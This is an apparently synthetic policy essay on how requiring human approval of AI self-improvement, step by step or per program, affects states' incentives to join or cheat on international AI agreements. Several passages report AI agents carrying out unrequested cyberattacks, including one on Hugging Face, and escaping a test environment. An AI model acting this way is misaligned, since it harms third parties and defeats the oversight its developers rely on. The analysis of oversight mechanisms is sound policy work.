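# Approval burden as a competitive cost and a reason to defect in international AI agreements

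## Human approval of AI self-improvement and what an agreement leaves open

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors with little or no human work. Many researchers, and recently some heads of government, worry that this process could advance too quickly for the people responsible for it to keep up. One limit scientists have proposed for an international agreement would allow AI to improve itself only with human approval.

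Under an approval rule, developers have to wait for answers, pay people to write and defend applications, and disclose work they would rather keep private. Together, these demands make up the *approval burden*. A government whose developers carry a heavier burden than their foreign rivals has a reason to stay out of an agreement, or to join and then cheat. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on the *approval unit*, the piece of work that one approval covers. It could be an experiment, a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) or a whole research program. The published proposals don't specify the unit, and there is little research on the effects of choosing one over another.

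### The wording of the 2024 red line

In AI policy, a red line is an AI behavior or use that states agree never to allow. The red line on self-improvement goes back to the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners. The statement proposed a ban on any AI that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and extended the ban to any AI that creates new systems at least as capable as itself.

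The IDAIS wording clearly forbids an AI from building its successor without anyone's consent, but it is much less clear about what it permits. A developer could ask for consent to a single change in the training code, a training run or two years of research, and call each an approved improvement. The approver could be an engineer, the company's board, a national regulator or an international inspector, since approval from any of them would be human approval. IDAIS also did not say whether consent lasts until somebody withdraws it or lapses when the first new model appears. The meaning of "assistance" is also unclear, because a person who only signs a form has approved the work but hardly assisted in it.

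Elsewhere in the same statement, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and an international audit to judge each country's rules. They did not link the register or the audit to the approval of self-improvement.

A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) discussed this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They held a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking, and reported that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The workshop produced four recommendations for developers, none of which supplies these criteria. It recommended that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are developed, detect AI agents that badly misuse computing power, tell their home governments quickly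 about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft.

Clymer and colleagues want developers to catch AI agents starting "unauthorized training runs", which requires having someone who authorizes runs. That would make the training run a natural unit of approval, though they do not propose it as one. They also warn developers against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A person who approves on the basis of an AI-written summary could therefore comply with the wording of the red line but fall short of their standard. The fast improvement that worries them most is a climb to catastrophic capabilities within, for example, one year, so an authorization valid for twelve months could cover the entire climb.

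### One research program under two rules

*Step-by-step approval* requires a human to approve each defined step of AI self-improvement before it starts. *Program-level authorization* is a single approval that covers a whole program for a set time or within set limits.

A hypothetical program shows how much these rules can differ. A company sets its AI agents to design a better model. The agents propose changes to the training method and test each one in a small experiment. The changes that work go into a full training run, and the resulting model takes over the design work. The program has 200 experiments and three training runs, with 80 experiments before the first run, 70 before the second and 50 before the third.

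| | Step-by-step approval | Program-level authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 203, one for each experiment and each training run | 1 |
| What the reviewer reads | The design of the next step, the data and computing power it needs, and all results so far | A plan for the whole program, with its aims, its ceiling on computing power, its safeguards and the findings that would stop it |
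| When | Before every step, while that step waits | Before experiment 1, and again only if the term runs out or the program reaches a limit |
| By whom | Perhaps company staff for experiments and a government official for training runs | Perhaps a licensing board or a senior official |
| What the developer may do without asking | Study finished steps and prepare the next application | Anything inside the limits |

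The row on who reviews is guesswork, since neither definition fixes the approver.

The rules differ most at experiment 81, by which point the first training run has produced a new model that is designing the experiments. With step-by-step approval, a reviewer can check how that model behaved in tests before letting it continue, but an official who authorized the whole program consented before the model existed. A careful official might have written pauses into the license, such as one for testing after every training run. But a pause that ends only when a human agrees is effectively another approval, and a license with enough of them becomes step-by-step approval.

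The word "step" can also be defined in different ways. If an agreement defined a step as a training run, the same program would need three approvals instead of 203, and the 200 experiments would go ahead on the developer's own decision. All of these counts are compatible with the demand for explicit human approval, so two governments could run identical programs and both report full compliance, although one had reviewed its developers 203 times and the other once. The number of reviews doesn't determine how much time they would take, since some could run at the same time.

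### Joining an agreement and keeping to it

The approval burden can deter a government at two points. The first is *participation*, the decision to join. A state weighs joining against staying out. If it stays out, it keeps its freedom but may lose whatever the members grant each other. IDAIS proposed that access to global markets should depend on a country's rules meeting the common standard. Such a measure would encourage states to join by making it expensive to stay out.

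*Defection* is breaking an agreement one has joined, openly or in secret. A member state's leaders consider whether skipping approvals would benefit the state, given what the other members are doing and how likely they are to notice. Defection and refusal to join need different remedies. Inspectors may catch a member that cheats, but they have no right to enter a state that never signed. Even if every member obeys a strict approval rule, the rule achieves little if it kept the main rival from joining.

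Game theorists often describe the temptation to defect with the prisoners' dilemma. In the original story the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, and yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Two states under an approval rule can be in the same position:

| | State B keeps the rule | State B breaks the rule |
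|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the rule** | Both carry the burden, neither gains on the other, and the risk of losing control of AI falls | A carries the burden and falls behind; B gains ground |
| **State A breaks the rule** | A gains ground; B carries the burden and falls behind | Neither carries the burden, and both race with the risk undiminished |

A can gain ground by skipping approvals if B keeps the rule, and can at least avoid falling behind by skipping them if B breaks it. Breaking the rule therefore looks better to A in both cases. B's leaders reason the same way, so both states break the rule (bottom right), though each would prefer that both keep it (top left).

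This argument assumes a ranking of the four outcomes that governments may not hold. A government that feared runaway AI in its own laboratories as much as in a rival's might prefer the top left outcome, where both sides keep the rule, even to a secret lead. It would then keep the rule for as long as it trusted the other side to do the same, which game theorists call an assurance game. The table also assumes that each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whereas real governments watch each other for years and can respond to a breach. The approval burden matters in either case, because it affects how much a state gains by cheating and how far an honest state falls behind. Whether that is enough to make cheating worthwhile depends on the size of these effects, which the table does not show.

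### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

The broadest recent appeal from governments is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by the President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders, released on 21 September. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, had signed by that date, as had the president of the European Commission. The United States and China had not signed. The list stayed open, so other countries may have joined since.

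The signatories want AI to stay under human direction, and they call for mandatory testing before deployment. Such testing could miss self-improvement, because a company may use a model in-house to design the next one and never release it. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the American and British government institutes were testing models only before external deployment. The signatories also want UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. That institution would bring governments together after the advance but would not require their approval beforehand.

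China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first bilateral dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The next round is scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

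It is unclear whether that round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a promise by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models. Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to move the dialogue forward, and Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next round. No report of a separate session seems to have been published by 5 December.

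An approval rule does not seem to have been on the agenda either. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a Chinese state-media account with a source close to the negotiations, listed three likely subjects: how to grade AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Approval burden raises the same competitive worry.

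The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding on military AI, but Bessent described the human control it calls for in two ways. In one interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". One operation can contain many decisions, so these are very different rules. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover AI research.

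Britain has come closest to addressing self-improvement by name. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for it. Under the first, AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. Stepping in implies that work is already under way, so the first guardrail would fit well with a single authorization plus close monitoring. It would not rule out approval before every step, and Burnham has not said which he prefers. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international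 standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

Companies have made similar promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA complains that the text lacks enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms, too, act on systems that are already running.

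The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, none of these texts specifies an approval unit for AI self-improvement, and no international agreement in force appears to do so. Unpublished drafts may be more exact. For now, a state that wanted to require human approval would have to choose the unit itself, without knowing what its rivals would choose.

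## Should one state adopt step-by-step approval before its rivals do?

A state that required approval for every step, while its rivals approved whole programs at once or required no approval, would be restraining itself alone. Writers on AI self-improvement disagree about whether anyone should do that. Some would accept restraint only if rivals verifiably did the same, because otherwise someone less careful might take the lead. Others want limits on self-improvement now, without waiting for a treaty. Nearly all of them are writing about pauses or limits, not about whether to approve single steps or whole programs, and many have companies in mind more than states, so their arguments need some adjusting before they fit an approval rule.

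### The case for waiting

In June 2026, the American company Anthropic set out its conditions for a pause. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. They think that full recursive self-improvement may be coming and that slowing down to prepare would probably be good if it could work. But they worry that a slowdown might let the "least cautious actors" catch up, which could leave everyone less safe.

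Favaro and Clark think a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. They would therefore want several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark expect cheating to be hard to catch, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and tempting, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and the other leading developers did the same.

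This argument concerns safety as well as commercial advantage. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one still builds the dangerous system, and the people most worried about it lose their influence over how it is built.

A month later, 1,386 employees from across the industry, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes a similar point. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that "this works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved,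 which a lab could do without slowing down.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic would take only one of his three steps unilaterally, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democracies, and then between democratic and authoritarian governments.

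Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. He thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) applies the same reasoning to America and China.

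Amodei cares a great deal about who the rival is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic explained this fear in a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, writing that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI might remove that need.

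Others oppose even Amodei's version of slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy was particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Inspections and recalls would be hard to apply to them, and he argued that China already leads in that market. Someone who holds this view would object to an approval rule even if it made American AI safer, because they see losing the AI race as the main danger.

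### The case for starting now

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He demanded "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it is too late (Raja, 2026, *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*). He argued that delay benefits only the big technology companies (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). He wanted the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines (The Next Web, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

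A week later, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. This limit depends on the state of safety research, so a rival's refusal to slow down is no reason to lift it, whereas Anthropic's conditions make a developer's restraint depend on what other developers do.

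Mark Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He supports Türk's call and wants governments to invest at the same time in hardware verification, which could make it possible to check compliance with a later deal between China and the United States. He would build verification while the limit is in force, whereas Favaro and Clark think it has to come first.

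Three civil-society groups took a position somewhere between these in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), released during the UN General Assembly in September. They want governments to limit self-improvement until it can be done safely. They complain that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and ask governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want an independent authority to require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems used only in-house. A common threshold needs other countries' agreement, so the groups want negotiations to start immediately.

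The best reason for a state to go first is that much of the danger comes from AI developed within its own borders. OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The country that hosted it would almost certainly be harmed too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that it would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that great-power competition becomes suicidally reckless if the technology is as dangerous as its makers believe. A government convinced of this would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. It would keep a strict approval rule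 whatever its rivals did, because breaking the rule would hurt it in every case.

The other reason is that rivals may follow. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Amodei, who describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few such conversations. In a recent example, Anthropic unilaterally committed in September to evaluators with employee-like access, and by November the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry.

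I would not stretch this evidence too far, but it does count for something.

 

Amodei is recalling his own company's experience, and the companies he describes compete for the same recruits and customers. A Chinese laboratory, or the government in Beijing, might feel much less pressure to copy them. Admitting evaluators also slows a developer far less than stopping work would, so rivals gave up little by doing the same.

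Developers and governments have already restrained themselves for short periods without a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their systems hacked outside sites, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Because both companies paused, the episode is weak evidence of what happens to a company that stops while its main rival continues. In June, Axios reported, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and one later returned in a limited form. The US government did not wait for China to do the same, but its order covered finished models, not the research that produces them.

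### Would restraint protect the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that calls for restraint are a way for leading American companies to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government places them in the banks, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He adds that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

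Other evidence adds to the suspicion. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that such measures might help the two companies compete but would do little to govern the technology's capabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while telling prospective investors that it is a "competitive advantage".

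Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, and sometimes a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check how much. A better reply is that a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Karpf himself believes Amodei's concern is genuine, and Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wants governments to take the warning seriously without using it as cover for entrenching American labs. Türk and the civil-society groups have no AI business to protect, and they want limits sooner than the companies do. Talk of a race can be self-serving too. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some people who promote it want government contracts and looser regulation.

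Karpf's remedy is for governments to write and enforce the rules. The effect of an approval rule would then depend heavily on whether it covered whole programs or individual steps. A program license that only companies with large legal departments could obtain would keep newcomers out and leave its holders fairly free. Step-by-step approval would probably burden whoever ran the most experiments, which today means the leading companies. Program-level authorization therefore seems more open to the suspicion that it favors those companies, unless small developers also had to seek approval for every step.

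### What carries over to approval rules

The case for waiting rests on the assumption that restraint makes a developer lose its lead. A long enough full pause would do that, but an approval rule only slows the work, and a state with a large enough lead could stay ahead despite some delay. Favaro and Clark's claim that a unilateral pause would change who leads therefore doesn't automatically apply to a state that adopts step-by-step approval.

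However, the delay could matter more as AI research speeds up. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. They explain this with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose that one round of research takes nine days of work and one day of review. A careful developer needs ten days, and a rival that skips the review needs nine. If AI then makes the work nine times faster, the careful developer needs two days and the rival needs one, so review has gone from a tenth of the careful developer's time to half. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that work stops during the review. It also overstates the effect of a legal rule on a developer that would have reviewed the work anyway, since the rule would delay that developer only by the extra review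 it requires.

A national rule would also remove one of the dilemmas that Martin describes. OpenAI and Anthropic each hesitate to slow down because the other might not. If the United States required step-by-step approval from both, neither would fall behind the other by complying, and only foreign developers could take advantage. The companies' reluctance to act alone is therefore not, by itself, a reason for the United States to wait. The worry that a less careful foreign rival could take the lead remains, and it applies to any rule that slows the leader.

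Verification might be harder under an approval rule than under a pause. Any large training run breaches a pause, but the same run may be legal under an approval rule, so an inspector has to find out whether a human approved it and what that person knew. Favaro and Clark's demand for clear triggers and an adjudicator also applies to an approval rule, since somebody has to decide what counts as a step and settle disputes about it.

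The case for starting now also has a gap, because Türk and Brakel want a limit and an approval rule does not by itself impose one. A reviewer could approve all 203 steps of the hypothetical program described earlier. Step-by-step approval would create the limit they want only if reviewers refused to approve work that nobody yet knew how to do safely. A government could also set a limit in a program-level license by capping how much of the research AI may do without people.

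The argument about danger at home applies to step-by-step approval only to the extent that reviewers can spot the danger. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents misbehaved while carrying out a task, so a reviewer who had read the plan beforehand might have seen nothing wrong with it. Step-by-step approval would have let that reviewer refuse the next step, if someone had noticed the misbehavior by then. A program license that required work to stop after such an incident could achieve much the same.

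A law is easy for rivals to see and copy, but a rival could copy the words "human approval" and define the unit of work that needs approval much more loosely than a single step.

The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. National legislation binds a country's own developers before any foreign rival has agreed to anything, so Amodei is in effect willing to accept some restraint by one state, though he wants to keep restricting chip exports to protect its lead. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes competitors do the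 same. Both men want binding rules, but they differ on how much a country can safely give up before its rivals follow. A state could also adopt step-by-step approval for a year and renew it only if its lead over rivals had not shrunk too much.

### The facts that divide the two sides

If approval delayed the leader by a few weeks and its lead were a year or more, most of the case for waiting for rivals would disappear, at least until the lead shrank. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a scenario with an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but that scenario assumes Washington first closes loopholes in its export controls.

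The two sides also disagree about what the rival is trying to do. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and care more about putting AI to use. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, likewise treats the idea of a race as an oversimplification. But Chinese companies may have different ambitions from the policymakers Chan described. President Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but Chatham House regards China's approach as similarly competitive. Neither Xi's statement nor Chan's testimony establishes whether Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones if they were ahead.

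It is also uncertain whether a rival would follow a stricter state's example. Amodei's examples concern companies, so the history of other technologies that some states licensed more strictly than others may be a better guide.

Whether a state should go first also depends on where the danger comes from. A state gains from going first, even if nobody follows, when most of the risk it faces comes from its own laboratories, but when most comes from a rival's, restraint at home adds little safety and may reduce its influence. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That figure does not separate the risk from American systems from the risk from Chinese ones, or show how much either would fall if its developers slowed down.

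Finally, nobody in this debate has shown how often a human approver would catch a dangerous step. Anthropic's experience with code is not encouraging. Its engineers missed bugs that later caused incidents on its website. When the company ran an automated reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of those bugs.

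## Should an agreement require the same approval unit of every party?

Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a state unwilling to restrain itself alone might still join an agreement that binds its rivals if it is confident enough that they will comply. If the agreement requires approval rules, that confidence depends partly on how closely the parties' rules have to match.

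A *uniform rule* would require the same approval unit of every party. If American developers needed permission for each training run, Chinese developers would too. *Equivalence* would require the same safety result of every party but let each state choose how to approve work. Other proposals rely much less on approvals and limit computing power, ban some kinds of research or open data centers to foreign auditors.

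### One unit for every party

None of the proposals discussed below argues for a single approval unit for AI self-improvement, so the case given here is built from more general arguments for harmonized regulation.

An agreement could define a step as any experiment or training run above a stated amount of computing power, and require an official to approve each one before it starts. Developers in every participating country would then need approval at the same points. National officials could still make the decisions, but none could license two years of research at once.

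If every party must use the same approval unit, states can't compete on leniency and still comply with the agreement. If the agreement requires only "human approval", a government that chooses a larger unit gives its rival a reason to choose an even larger one, and both may end up requiring one signature per program without breaking the agreement. If the agreement specifies the unit, a government that uses a larger one violates it, and the other parties have grounds to object.

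Export controls already work a little like this. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe the "no undercut" policy, under which members of export control regimes share information about their decisions so that a buyer cannot "shop around" for a willing exporter. Trager and colleagues also expect country-by-country regulation of AI to leave some places with inadequate rules and others with disjointed ones. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues more broadly that one country's AI policies affect other countries, and favors an international body with binding authority. Neither work applies its argument to approval units.

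A government could still interpret a uniform rule loosely. If it let its developers file ten related experiments as one, the hypothetical program described earlier would need 23 approvals instead of 203. It could also keep the count at 203 and have an official approve each application after a five-minute review, because a common unit sets how often developers must apply without setting how carefully officials review each application.

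Measuring steps by computing power would not settle the matter either. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that any such measure raises, such as whether to count the computing power that produced artificial training data, and whether to count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. They warn that jurisdictions with similar-looking rules could answer differently, so that a model is covered in one place but not in another. Their warning is about American states, but rival countries would have at least as much reason to choose the answer that suits them.

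The main objection to a shared unit is that it may soon become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to new training methods and to the time it spent "thinking" before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, so if every country had adopted that threshold, none would have covered the model.

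If countries have different rules, they might not all make the same mistakes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that competition among private governance bodies allows experimentation in how to govern AI. This argument applies only partly to states, because the private bodies in that scheme answer to a government that can certify them, and the paper also describes a single legal standard for the whole United States as preferable.

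A supporter of the uniform rule can reply that the common unit should be a minimum standard. Trager and colleagues note that many countries treat international aviation standards as a baseline and add further requirements. States could likewise review smaller steps than the standard requires, but not larger ones. A technical body could update the standard as methods changed. That would answer most of the objection, but governments would have to let an international body redefine what their most valuable companies need permission to do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* predicts that states will be reluctant to delegate such decisions, at least at first.

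A uniform rule also does nothing to prevent secret violations. It might even make them more tempting, since a state that wanted a lighter burden could no longer get one lawfully. And identical wording would not guarantee that every party bore the same burden.

### A common result, with national methods

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or projects. Each state would write its own laws and supervise its own developers. The organization would check that those laws met an agreed minimum and that the state's regulators could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues give governments flexibility over the regulatory mechanism, partly to preserve their sovereignty.

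The example uses three approval units, with separate licenses for models, companies and data centers. A developer would need a license for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the national regulator beforehand about the training procedure, data and hardware. Companies that train models above a certain scale would also need a license, which would depend on their security and compliance record. Data centers with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need one too, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

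Under these rules, the company in the hypothetical program would need its own license and, if its three training runs were large enough, approval for them. Another certified state might also review every experiment, and both states could hold the same certificate.

Governments might find this easier to accept than a uniform rule because their own regulators would deal with their own companies. Trager and colleagues contrast this approach with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sends inspectors to nuclear sites. A country with leading AI laboratories would worry that foreign inspectors might steal its secrets. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the international organization to monitor their companies. Governments would care about certification because other members could refuse to trade in AI with uncertified states.

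Equivalence is difficult to apply because it needs a way to tell whether two methods are equally safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that many would let safety test results decide whether a developer may continue. But researchers regard such testing as immature. Changing a test's wording can change a model's score significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

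Even with a reliable test, states could disagree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests so clear that a failure to stop would be indefensible. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed an international treaty, want developers to prove that a model is safe. When the evidence is uncertain, a state that follows Righetti would let the work continue, and one that follows Miotti and Wasil would stop it. The proposals also set different thresholds for when oversight should begin, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

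A state could exploit this uncertainty by authorizing an entire self-improvement program once and insisting that its license was as safe as a rival's 203 reviews, which the rival could not disprove. A uniform rule would make that single authorization a violation. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore move its most ambitious self-improvement work into a defense program, where the certificate would not apply.

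One answer is to judge regulators by what they achieve. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, assesses countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws. Trager and colleagues propose that the AI organization do something similar. However, FATF assessors can count investigations and seized assets, while a regulator that had prevented an AI from running out of control might have nothing comparable to show.

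Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, offers a more measurable approach. She proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, including rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. She does not present this as a form of equivalence, but it could serve as one. Each state would approve work however it liked until a warning sign appeared, and then all of them would have to slow or stop the agreed steps. The parties would still need to agree on how to measure AI's share of research, and a government could delay the restrictions by choosing a measure that understates it.

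Scholefield and colleagues propose a different kind of treaty, in which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance above a computing threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This approach would depend less on model tests, since weak security or poor governance could also count against a developer. It would also take some discretion away from the home government, which would make it less like pure equivalence and probably harder to win support for.

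### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A state that wanted to offer program-level authorization as its national method could find support in a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulation of the most advanced AI to apply to large companies as entities rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce the most advanced systems.

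Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is closer to banking than to drug manufacturing. A drug changes little after it ships, so regulators can examine each one. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of a problem elsewhere in the bank, so much financial regulation applies to the institution as a whole. On this view, a regulator would examine how an AI developer trains, tests and guards its systems, and whether its staff could sabotage them.

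This resembles program-level authorization because the regulator's judgment covers a large body of work, including experiments that nobody had planned when the supervision began. But the $1 billion test determines only which companies the law covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what those companies should have to do. Legislators could require one license, regular reports or even approval of every training run. Another difference is that program-level authorization expires, while supervision of a company continues as long as the company spends enough to meet the test.

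For self-improvement, regulating companies has one advantage over regulating models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a large, regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then training a successor that falls below the regulatory threshold. It is hard to say whether the successor should count as regulated, particularly if people also contributed to the discovery, and the same question arises if that successor designs another. A regulator of the company would not have to answer it, because its oversight already covers everything the company builds.

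A regulator who has accepted a company's procedures, however, may hear about a dangerous experiment only after it has finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the safety of a widely used AI system requires continuous supervision, and they would presumably recommend it here too. But continuous supervision can reveal a problem without giving anyone the right to stop the next step, so the law would also have to include a power to pause.

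Governments could also exploit the spending test. A government could divide a $2.7 billion program among three laboratories, so that each spent $900 million and stayed below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for regulating closely related companies as a group, which would deal with an obvious split. Free chips and electricity from the state would be harder to account for, because the laboratories would appear to spend less than the value of what they used.

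### Limits on computing and research

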